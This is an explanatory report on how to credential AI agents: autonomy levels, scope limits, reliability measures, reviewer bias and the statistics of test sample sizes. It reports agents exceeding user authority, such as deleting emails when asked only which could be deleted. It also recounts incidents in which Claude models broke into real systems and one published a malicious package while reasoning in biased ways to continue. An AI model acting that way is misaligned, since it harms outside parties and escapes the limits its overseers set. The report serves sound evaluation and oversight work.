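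A new harness can also change an agent's behaviour. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks in several harnesses. The model exceeded its user's authority in 13.5 percent of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9 percent in Anthropic's.

### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by what is left for the user to do. It illustrates all five with one agent and one request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

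At level 1, the user is an *operator*, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code. At level 2, the user is a *collaborator*, who divides the work with the agent, edits its plan and can take over at any point. At level 3, the user is a *consultant*, who gives preferences and expert advice when asked, while the agent does most of the work. At level 4, the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs consent for an important step. At level 5, the user is an *observer*, who has activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

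Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability. For example, a developer could require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a simple one run alone on a simple task. They propose autonomy certificates that would cap the level for an agent with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. As in the Profile, a new tool could invalidate the certificate.

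Their test for the level does not fit this argument well. Testers would run the agent without help, then gradually add user involvement until it passed a threshold for success. This measures how much help the agent needs, which depends largely on its ability. A capable agent could pass without help and receive level 5 even if its developer requires it to ask permission. The approval logs that Hsu and colleagues rely on are better evidence of how independently the agent operates in use.

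Feng and colleagues' five levels describe the human's role more fully than Hsu and colleagues' tiers, which don't separate rewriting an agent's plan from advising on it. Rewriting, advising on and approving a plan require different skills and screens. The levels also allow for users who are themselves AI agents. But they don't distinguish between actions, so an agent that writes reports and one that wires money could both be at level 5. They also don't require a tested safe state at that level, where the user can only switch the agent off. A credential could use the tiers and action classes to set the limits, and the user roles to specify what the supervising person must be able to do.

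### Agents with open-ended jobs

Bounded claims work best for agents with narrow jobs. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts an airline's support agent, which may have tools only for tasks such as looking up tickets and giving refunds, with general-purpose agents such as ChatGPT's agent mode, which can see a screen and use the keyboard and mouse. For the airline agent, A⁺ follows from the list of tools. But a general-purpose agent can click the mouse to read a page, send a message or release a payment, so permission to use the mouse could cover almost all twelve action classes.

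One solution is to issue a credential for each use instead of for the whole agent. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending operational design domains from driving to AI systems in general, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. A company could hold a credential for an agent that books travel on two named websites while software blocks all other sites. The credential would not cover the same agent without those blocks. Restricting the agent this way gives up some of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose agent attractive.

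Published designs for safe deployment assume that an institution can list an agent's tools in advance and that the agent cannot acquire more while it runs. Hsu and colleagues concede that their method has trouble here, because institutions with many old systems may find such a list hard to produce. In their draft, they recommend close scrutiny of any deployment without a list and ask readers whether the framework should allow for these cases.

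### Platforms that host thousands of agents

Some companies have built platforms where their staff create agents. According to Hsu and colleagues, the bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform. The payments company Stripe connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. A Profile for an entire platform would be too broad to limit anything, and testing each agent from scratch would take too long.

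Hsu and colleagues propose a Platform Baseline Profile, which limits every agent the platform hosts. For every session s, the autonomy tier T(s) must stay at or below a stated maximum unless the session passes a stated approval step. The available actions A(s) must all belong to a stated set, and the platform must enforce that set in software, because a written policy would not stop an agent from trying other actions. No session may reach data outside its authorised context, and the platform must keep a permanent record of what each session could do.

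A single session that exceeds the ceiling would disprove the claim. An agent built on the platform still needs its own Profile, because the ceiling covers containment and not the quality of the agent's work. But the platform's records can supply much of that Profile automatically.

The drawback is that if the platform's claim fails, every Profile that rests on it becomes void, and a bank could lose the assurance for thousands of agents on the same day. Hsu and colleagues also say that testing the limits against deliberate attempts to break them is an unsolved problem at this scale.

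### Teams of agents

A team of agents can do things that no member can do alone. One agent might retrieve account data, a second prepare a payment and a third submit it. Adding up the members' separate permissions can therefore understate what the team can do.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this for a simple model. Let cl(X) be everything a system can reach when it starts with the abilities X. Suppose that u₁ is the ability to read customer records, u₂ the ability to send email outside the company, and f a leak of customer data, which requires both. Then

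cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each agent passes a check for f on its own, but the pair fails. The proof shows that separate checks cannot guarantee a safe team, though it doesn't estimate how often real teams are unsafe. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known for decades that attackers can combine harmless permissions into a harmful one. Spera works for a company that makes AI products and has a provisional patent on the method, but the proof doesn't depend on that.

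Institutions can look for such combinations before the agents start work. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) analyses how several agents' permissions might combine across a company's departments, so that staff can redesign those permissions or add approval steps. A system can also review the agents' combined output. In controlled experiments in *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), this cut the rate at which prohibited uses went through from 86 percent to zero, without blocking authorised work.

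Hsu and colleagues would give the team its own Profile. The Profile's domain would include every member's domain and the channel through which the agents exchange messages, tasks and access rights. Its action classes would include any that arise only when the agents are combined, and testers would test the team as a whole.

### Can an agent tell that it has left its scope?

A precise scope is of limited use if the agent doesn't notice when it exceeds that scope. Hsu and colleagues want agents to halt, refuse or escalate when a request falls outside their domain. For example, a market research agent should refuse to act on a margin call (a demand that an investor put up more money).

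Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In a typical case, a user asks which emails could be deleted and the agent deletes some. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) and high effort (19.1 percent). The researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions available, so real access controls would have stopped some of these errors.

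Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that didn't. The agents chose when to ask, so this difference doesn't prove that asking prevented errors, but it supports including in the control envelope a way for the agent to reach a person.

Clearer instructions made a much larger difference in another experiment. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. With the original, loosely worded requests, Claude Code made out-of-scope changes in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. When the researchers added a sentence to each request stating its limits, none of the agents made an out-of-scope change. One such sentence said that the agent could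 delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a particular user and project.

In many cases where an agent seems not to recognise a boundary, the reason may therefore be that nobody stated it. But Yang and colleagues took their added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. They didn't test partial or mistaken limits, which are likely when busy staff write them.

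Even when the scope is clear, it can be hard to recognise some of its boundaries. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) treats every later safety guarantee as void once a system leaves its certified domain, and calls for a planned move to a safe state at that point. The paper also identifies as unsolved the problem that the check for whether the system is still inside its domain may itself become unreliable if conditions drift away from those at certification.

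In Hsu and colleagues' second example, an agent sorts alerts about possible money laundering. Its scope covers two patterns, structuring (splitting up transactions to avoid notice) and the rapid movement of funds. Laundering through false trade deals is out of scope, but alerts don't arrive with the correct label. The agent could mistake a trade scheme for ordinary rapid movement of funds and recommend that an analyst dismiss the alert. Software that checks permissions would not block this, because the agent is allowed to read the file, draft the explanation and make the recommendation.

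## What evidence shows that an agent is reliable within its scope?

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do its job badly, so a credential also needs evidence of how often the agent does its permitted work correctly and how serious its failures are. Testers can gather that evidence in six main ways, listed roughly in order of how closely they resemble the job.

| Evidence | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
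|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | A model answers set questions | Knowledge, in a form that allows comparison | Whether the model acts well on what it knows |
| Benchmark | An agent does set tasks in a test environment | Ability to finish tasks and follow rules | Work with the institution's own data, tools and staff |
| Simulated cases | An agent deals with invented people or events | Responses to rare and dangerous situations | How real people behave |
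| Silent running | An agent receives live cases and records what it would do | Performance on the current mix of cases | The effects of its actions |
| Supervised live work | An agent acts and a person checks | Performance with real users and tools | What would happen without the person |
| Measured outcomes | Researchers compare results with and without the agent | Benefit and harm | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

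Evidence from lower in the table generally deserves more weight because it requires less guesswork about how the agent will do the actual job. But it takes longer to collect, and emergencies are rare in ordinary work, so it is easier to test how an agent handles them in a simulation, which can present a hundred in an afternoon.

### From exam scores to real users

A randomised study led by the University of Oxford shows how much can go wrong when people use a model that has the relevant knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o,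 Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would.

Without human users, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others received a good suggestion but didn't use it.

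Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this result. Scores on medical exam questions did not, and neither did simulated patients. When a language model played the patient, it identified a relevant condition in about 60 percent of cases, far more often than people did. The three chatbots tested are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The study's design is still a good way to test any agent that relies on the public for information, such as one that asks patients about side effects before it renews a prescription.

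Benchmarks are closer to an agent's job than exam questions are, but they also contain mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some tasks had ambiguous instructions, and others had wrong answers in the key, so an agent could lose marks for a correct answer.

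High benchmark scores don't guarantee good results on a company's own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index of benchmark results.

Results from live use can also vary widely within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's agents perform in its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A credential based on the 46 percent average would understate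 the agents' reliability on the checks and greatly overstate it on the coding.

Silent running can expose this kind of gap before it affects anyone. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) took a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants and tested it on new patients, hiding its predictions from the clinicians. Its score measured how well it ranked affected infants above unaffected ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial. The researchers traced the fall to changes in the patients' ages, which kidney was blocked and the image format. After they corrected for these changes, the score rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

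Silent running works better for a model that makes one prediction per case than for an agent that works in steps. Once the agent proposes something different from what the person did, the rest of the case follows from the person's action, so it no longer shows what the agent's choice would have led to.

Researchers need a comparison group to measure whether an AI tool improves outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes. In a sample of visits rated by independent doctors, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. But there was no significant difference in how many patients later reported feeling better. The tool only advised clinicians, so the study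 doesn't show how reliable an agent would be working alone.

### Succeeding on average and succeeding every time

An agent is reliable if it keeps doing a task when someone repeats or rephrases the request, and if people can anticipate and survive its failures. A benchmark that runs each task once mostly measures capability, which is whether the agent can do the task.

Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of repairing any given payment correctly, and each attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of getting eight in a row right is

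0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

So if it repairs eight payments a day, it will have a day without errors only about 43 percent of the time. Testers call this measure pass^k, the chance of success on all of k runs. For a set of T tasks, where pₜ is the chance of success on task t,

average success = (1/T) Σ pₜ  and  pass^k = (1/T) Σ pₜᵏ

A different agent could also average 90 percent by always succeeding at nine kinds of payment and always failing at the tenth. Its pass^8 would be 90 percent. A bank could prevent these failures by removing the tenth kind of payment from the agent's scope. That wouldn't work for an agent that fails at random, because it could fail at any kind of payment. A single run of each task gives both agents the same score.

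Real agents tend to fall between these extremes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, the model would have succeeded on all six runs for only one task in 64.

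Coding benchmarks often report a more flattering measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the payment agent, pass@8 is almost 100 percent. That figure is useful when a program can try eight solutions and keep the one that works, but it is the wrong measure for payments because every attempt sends money.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, developed the fullest set of reliability measures so far. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that contained no known errors.

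The researchers ran every task five times. They also rephrased each request in five ways, made tools fail with 20 percent probability, and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

| Dimension | What the measures compare | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions and cost across repeated runs | Outcomes still varied, even among the newest models; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
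| Robustness | Accuracy before and after tool failures, format changes and rephrasing | Most models coped with failures and format changes; rephrasing still hurt many |
| Predictability | Confidence against actual success, by two separate measures and one combined | Average confidence became more accurate; the ability to tell good work from bad did not improve on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the breaches were | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest breach |

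Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the more open-ended GAIA tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Their measure of consistent outcomes is strict. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, the task scores

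(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, so the measure makes sense only when read alongside the agent's accuracy.

Predictability includes both calibration and the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, and an agent that is supposed to ask for help needs the second. An agent that reports 80 percent confidence in everything and succeeds 80 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its confidence to decide which fifth of its work to check. Hsu and colleagues' tier T3 relies on agents escalating when they are uncertain, so an institution that wants to use that tier needs evidence that an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

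The results come from only two benchmarks, which cover few of the jobs agents do, and each model ran in only one harness per benchmark. An AI system judged the safety breaches and could have misjudged some. Sufficiently capable agents may eventually become consistent at narrow jobs anyway, since an agent that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time has little room to vary, and models later than those tested may be closer to this. But an issuer can't assume consistency from an average score, and repeating the tests costs little compared with an accident.

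*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, builds on the four dimensions. For agents that keep memories or act on outside systems, it adds the ability to recover from errors and to remain under control. It also recommends measuring the agent's whole sequence of actions. An agent that makes two mistaken transfers but ends with the right account balance would pass a test that checks only the final balance.

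### What a time horizon means

METR's time horizons are among the best-known measures of what agents can do. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. The model itself may finish much faster. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the expert's time, h is the 50 percent horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

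*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models in November 2026 reached a 50 percent horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Success half the time is far below what most employers would accept from an agent working alone. METR also uses an 80 percent horizon, which is shorter by an amount that depends on b. If b were 1, chosen here only for easy arithmetic, a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would imply an 80 percent horizon of under seven hours and a 99 percent horizon of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't report horizons at 99 percent because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

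The exact number of hours is also uncertain. METR times people on most of its tasks and averages the successful attempts. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting errors in those times might cut the leading models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out a cut of zero or of 60 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis, so the trend is better established than any single model's horizon.

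Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

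The main problem with basing a credential on METR's tasks is that they are unlike most jobs. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. When METR added tasks that need more judgment, the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

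In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. These multiples are rough, because the benchmark estimates are extrapolated from other test scores and companies may define a completed task differently from METR. They are still consistent with OpenAI's 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours. A long time horizon is a good reason to test an agent for a demanding job, but it is weak evidence that the agent already does the job reliably.

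### Floors, and labels for evidence

An average can hide a rare but serious failure. To score safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a breach by its average severity and subtract the result from one. A minor breach has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a minor breach in 4 percent of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a serious breach, such as exposing customers' data, in 1 percent of tasks. For this reason, the researchers leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate constraint.

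In their Agent Reliability Profile, Hsu and colleagues call such a constraint a floor. If an agent fails one, the institution cannot issue the Profile, even if the agent's average performance is high. The coding agent's three minimum requirements are examples. The tests that Hsu and colleagues propose also check whether an agent uses its tools properly, escalates when it should and reaches a safe state after a failure. Separate tests cover the quality of the work itself. A floor's value depends on the situations that testers create for it, because an agent with no reason to attempt a forbidden payment has not shown that it would refrain.

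Hsu and colleagues also require a label on each important statement in the Profile showing its source. The label records whether someone measured the fact, checked it against the running configuration, took it from a signed document or relied on a statement from a named owner. It can also record that there is no evidence.

These labels make contradictions easier to find. For example, a bank's policy may limit an agent to reading customer files, while the agent's access key also lets it change them. Without labels, the Profile might describe access as read-only, whereas labels would show the conflict between the policy and the configuration, so testers would know to check what the agent can really do. The same labels would have helped readers of Doctronic's results in Utah, where the company itself rated how serious its disputed cases were.

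### The reviewer as a measuring instrument

Supervised live work usually produces an agreement rate, the share of an agent's decisions that a reviewer endorses. This rate depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. Suppose a share e of the agent's proposals are wrong. The reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects a share f of the right ones. The share of all proposals that the reviewer rejects is then

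r = e × c + (1 − e) × f

If a reviewer approves everything by habit, c and f are both zero, and the agreement rate is 100 percent no matter how bad the agent is.

Even specialists can make many more mistakes when a computer suggests a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the correct rating about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 45 percent.

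Hsu and colleagues propose several checks on whether approvals are genuine. Software would log how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Reviewers should also see exactly which file, account or record an action will affect.

Approval times need to be compared with the length and difficulty of each case. A reviewer who approves a long code change in three seconds hasn't read it, but three seconds may be enough to check a changed postcode. If approval times are the same for simple and complex cases, or fall steadily over a shift, the reviewer is probably approving by habit.

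If reviewers rarely edit or reject an agent's proposals, the agent may be excellent or the reviewers may be inattentive. To find out which, the institution can occasionally insert proposals it knows are wrong and measure how often reviewers catch them. The software blocks these proposals before they take effect, so a missed error does no harm.

The results can also correct the agreement rate. Rearranging the formula gives the agent's error rate:

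e = (r − f) / (c − f)

Suppose reviewers reject 2 percent of an agent's proposals, catch 40 percent of planted errors and never reject a correct proposal. The agent's real error rate is then about 5 percent, although reviewers agree with it 98 percent of the time. Utah set a pass mark close to that agreement rate for the first phase of Legion's trial, without correcting for the errors that reviewers miss.

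The calculation works only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as the agent's real ones. If they are easier, reviewers seem to catch a larger share of the real errors than they do, and the agent seems more reliable than it is. Reviewers who expect planted errors may also pay more attention, which improves safety, but their catch rate would then fall if the planting stopped.

Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention, but an attentive reviewer can still be wrong by sharing the agent's mistaken assumption or lacking the same information, as could happen in Utah if a patient forgot to mention an illness. Institutions can reduce this problem by having some experts decide a sample of cases before they see the agent's answer, and by checking how cases turned out.

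### When an agent misjudges whether a setting is real

A test predicts how an agent will behave in use only if the agent behaves the same way in both settings. Models can sometimes recognise a test, and they can also mistake a real setting for one. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

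The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures by models that mistook real targets for part of an exercise. Anthropic later concluded that it had relied too much on the models' own explanations.

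Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the incident after editing the evidence it could see. Stronger hints that the setting was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw each piece of evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic called this biased reasoning because the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue.

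The other models behaved differently. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but carried on in most re-runs. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. A tester who saw only one run of either model could easily have misjudged it.

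Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe in Mythos 5. They had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The tests were also too imprecise to settle a choice during training between two versions of the model. One version was trained with early exercises that rewarded it for accepting that it could not finish a task. The version without those exercises scored slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

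One remedy is to add the missing situation to the tests. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The software that ran the test tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

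The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. Their restraint in the other runs is encouraging, but the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a fake one. A more convincing simulation would help, though Anthropic found this difficult to achieve because messages written by an AI system can reveal that the setting is simulated.

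Better training also appears to help. In simulated tests, the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning. A version that Anthropic trained from the same midpoint in training, with more exercises on respecting limits, averaged about 2.8. This improvement was measured in only 12 scenarios, which Anthropic designed after it knew what to look for. The company did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

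Anthropic is extending its tests to tasks that run for thousands of steps, tasks that are impossible as stated, and teams of agents. It expects that gaps remain, and says that building tests that represent real use is an open research problem. It has also agreed to give METR wide access to staff and records for an independent investigation. This matters because most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic itself.

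Such incidents can happen without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

Until tests predict such behaviour better, an issuer can ask for two more kinds of evidence. The first is whether the agent acts differently when testers change the signs that a setting is real but keep the task the same. The second is whether the control envelope holds even if the agent misjudges its surroundings. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and a tester could have checked that connection without knowing anything about the model.

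## How many cases are enough?

An agent that gets 250 prescription renewals right in a row may never make a mistake, or it may average one mistake in every hundred renewals and have been lucky. An issuer can easily calculate the highest error rate consistent with that record and use it to decide how many cases a credential needs.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of cases, and a failure in one case makes a failure in the next neither more nor less likely. Its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent is called the 95 percent upper bound. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the general formula, which at this level of confidence is

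p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have performed more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication.

If an agent completes 250 cases without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 1.19 percent. After 1,000 cases without a failure, the bound is 0.30 percent. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level, an agent needs 29,956 cases without a failure. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in the first nine months of 2026, and at that pace it would need more than 37 years to complete that many.

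The agent may well be much better than the bound. But as Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) point out, even if no patient in one group has a severe drug reaction, three patients in another group of the same size could quite possibly have one.

### What Legion's pass marks can show

Most agents make some errors, so a pass mark has to allow for a few. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set Legion's pass mark at above 98 percent agreement for the first 250 requests, which allows four disagreements, and above 99 percent for the next 1,000, which allows nine.

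The upper bound is the true disagreement rate at which an agent would have that few disagreements or fewer only 5 percent of the time. Four disagreements in 250 cases is a rate of 1.6 percent, but the upper bound is about 3.6 percent. Nine in 1,000 is a rate of 0.9 percent, with an upper bound of about 1.6 percent.

The chance that an agent with a true disagreement rate p passes the first phase is

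P(pass) = Σ C(250, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 250.

| True disagreement rate | Passes first phase | Passes second phase | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 13% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The first phase is a weak filter. An agent with a true disagreement rate of 2 percent, which doesn't meet the standard, still passes 44 percent of the time. The second phase stops nearly all such agents, but doctors review those cases only after the prescriptions have gone out. An agent with a 3 percent rate that passed the first phase by luck would produce about 30 disputed prescriptions in the second. Ending the phase at the tenth disagreement, which is already enough to fail the agent, would cut this to ten, after about 333 cases on average.

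A test can also reject a good agent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends setting limits on the chances of passing a bad agent and rejecting a good one before choosing the number of cases. For example, an issuer needs roughly 1,300 cases to have at most a 5 percent chance of passing an agent that fails 2 percent of the time and at most a 10 percent chance of rejecting one that fails 1 percent of the time.

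*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes comparing the confidence bound, rather than the raw score, with the pass mark, and adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". In its example, an agent needs to pass 85 percent of the time, but after 50 trials the lower bound on its pass rate is 78.9 percent, so testers can't yet confirm that it meets the mark.

With 95 percent bounds in each direction, this rule would pass Legion's AI in the first phase if it had at most one disagreement in 250 cases, and fail it if it had ten or more. If it had two to nine, doctors would have to review more cases. In the second phase, the AI could have at most four disagreements in 1,000 cases.

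### What breaks the simple sum

These calculations treat each case as a separate trial. But suppose the 250 requests come from 50 patients with five requests each. If the AI misunderstands a patient's history once, it may do so every time. Survey statisticians adjust for this with

effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of cases per patient and ρ measures how alike one patient's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 250 requests are worth only 83 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean record rises from 1.2 to 3.5 percent. For the same reason, running one test task 50 times is much weaker evidence about the whole job than running 50 different tasks.

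Such assumptions are easy to overlook once a certificate exists. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical certificates for agents' multi-step tasks, warns that audits don't test the assumptions behind these certificates. Changing those assumptions can substantially change what an issuer can certify.

Agents that check each other's work may also fail together. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the tasks where at least one did. If two agents were each wrong 2 percent of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.04 percent of cases. With that much overlap, both would be wrong in about 1.9 percent, so the second agent would add very little protection. Using a different model reduced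 the overlap, but choosing one from a different vendor brought no clear further benefit.

A large total can also hide a small number of cases of one type. If 230 of the 250 renewals are for one common antidepressant and only 20 are for all the others, a clean record gives an upper bound of 14 percent for those others. Drug-safety specialists already apply the rule of three to age and sex groups separately, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. When the test cases have a different mix from real use, testers can reweight the results:

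overall failure rate = Σ wᵢ eᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of real cases of type i and eᵢ is the failure rate for that type. This corrects the mix, but the estimate for a type with 20 cases still rests on 20 cases.

Serious errors need to be counted separately, because an agreement rate treats all disagreements alike. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that a new version of an agent go live only if it passes every repeated trial of its safety rules, whatever its score on other work. That is a sensible minimum, but a perfect score on 250 independent safety cases still leaves an upper bound of 1.2 percent on the failure rate.

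Reviewers must also be able to detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harm in a drug trial to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. If doctors notice only 40 percent of dangerous renewals and find none in 250 renewals, the upper bound on the true rate rises from 1.19 percent to about 3 percent (1.19 / 0.4).

Combining different kinds of work causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent drafts 9,900 emails and makes 100 payments without an error. The combined record gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the error rate, but the payments alone give a bound of 3 percent. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting each claim to a single scope.

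### Looking at the results as they arrive

A company that can keep testing until the results look good has a better chance of passing than the table suggests. If it can repeat Legion's first phase with a fresh batch of cases after each failure, an agent with a 2 percent error rate has an 82 percent chance of passing within three attempts. An agent with a 3 percent error rate has a 34 percent chance.

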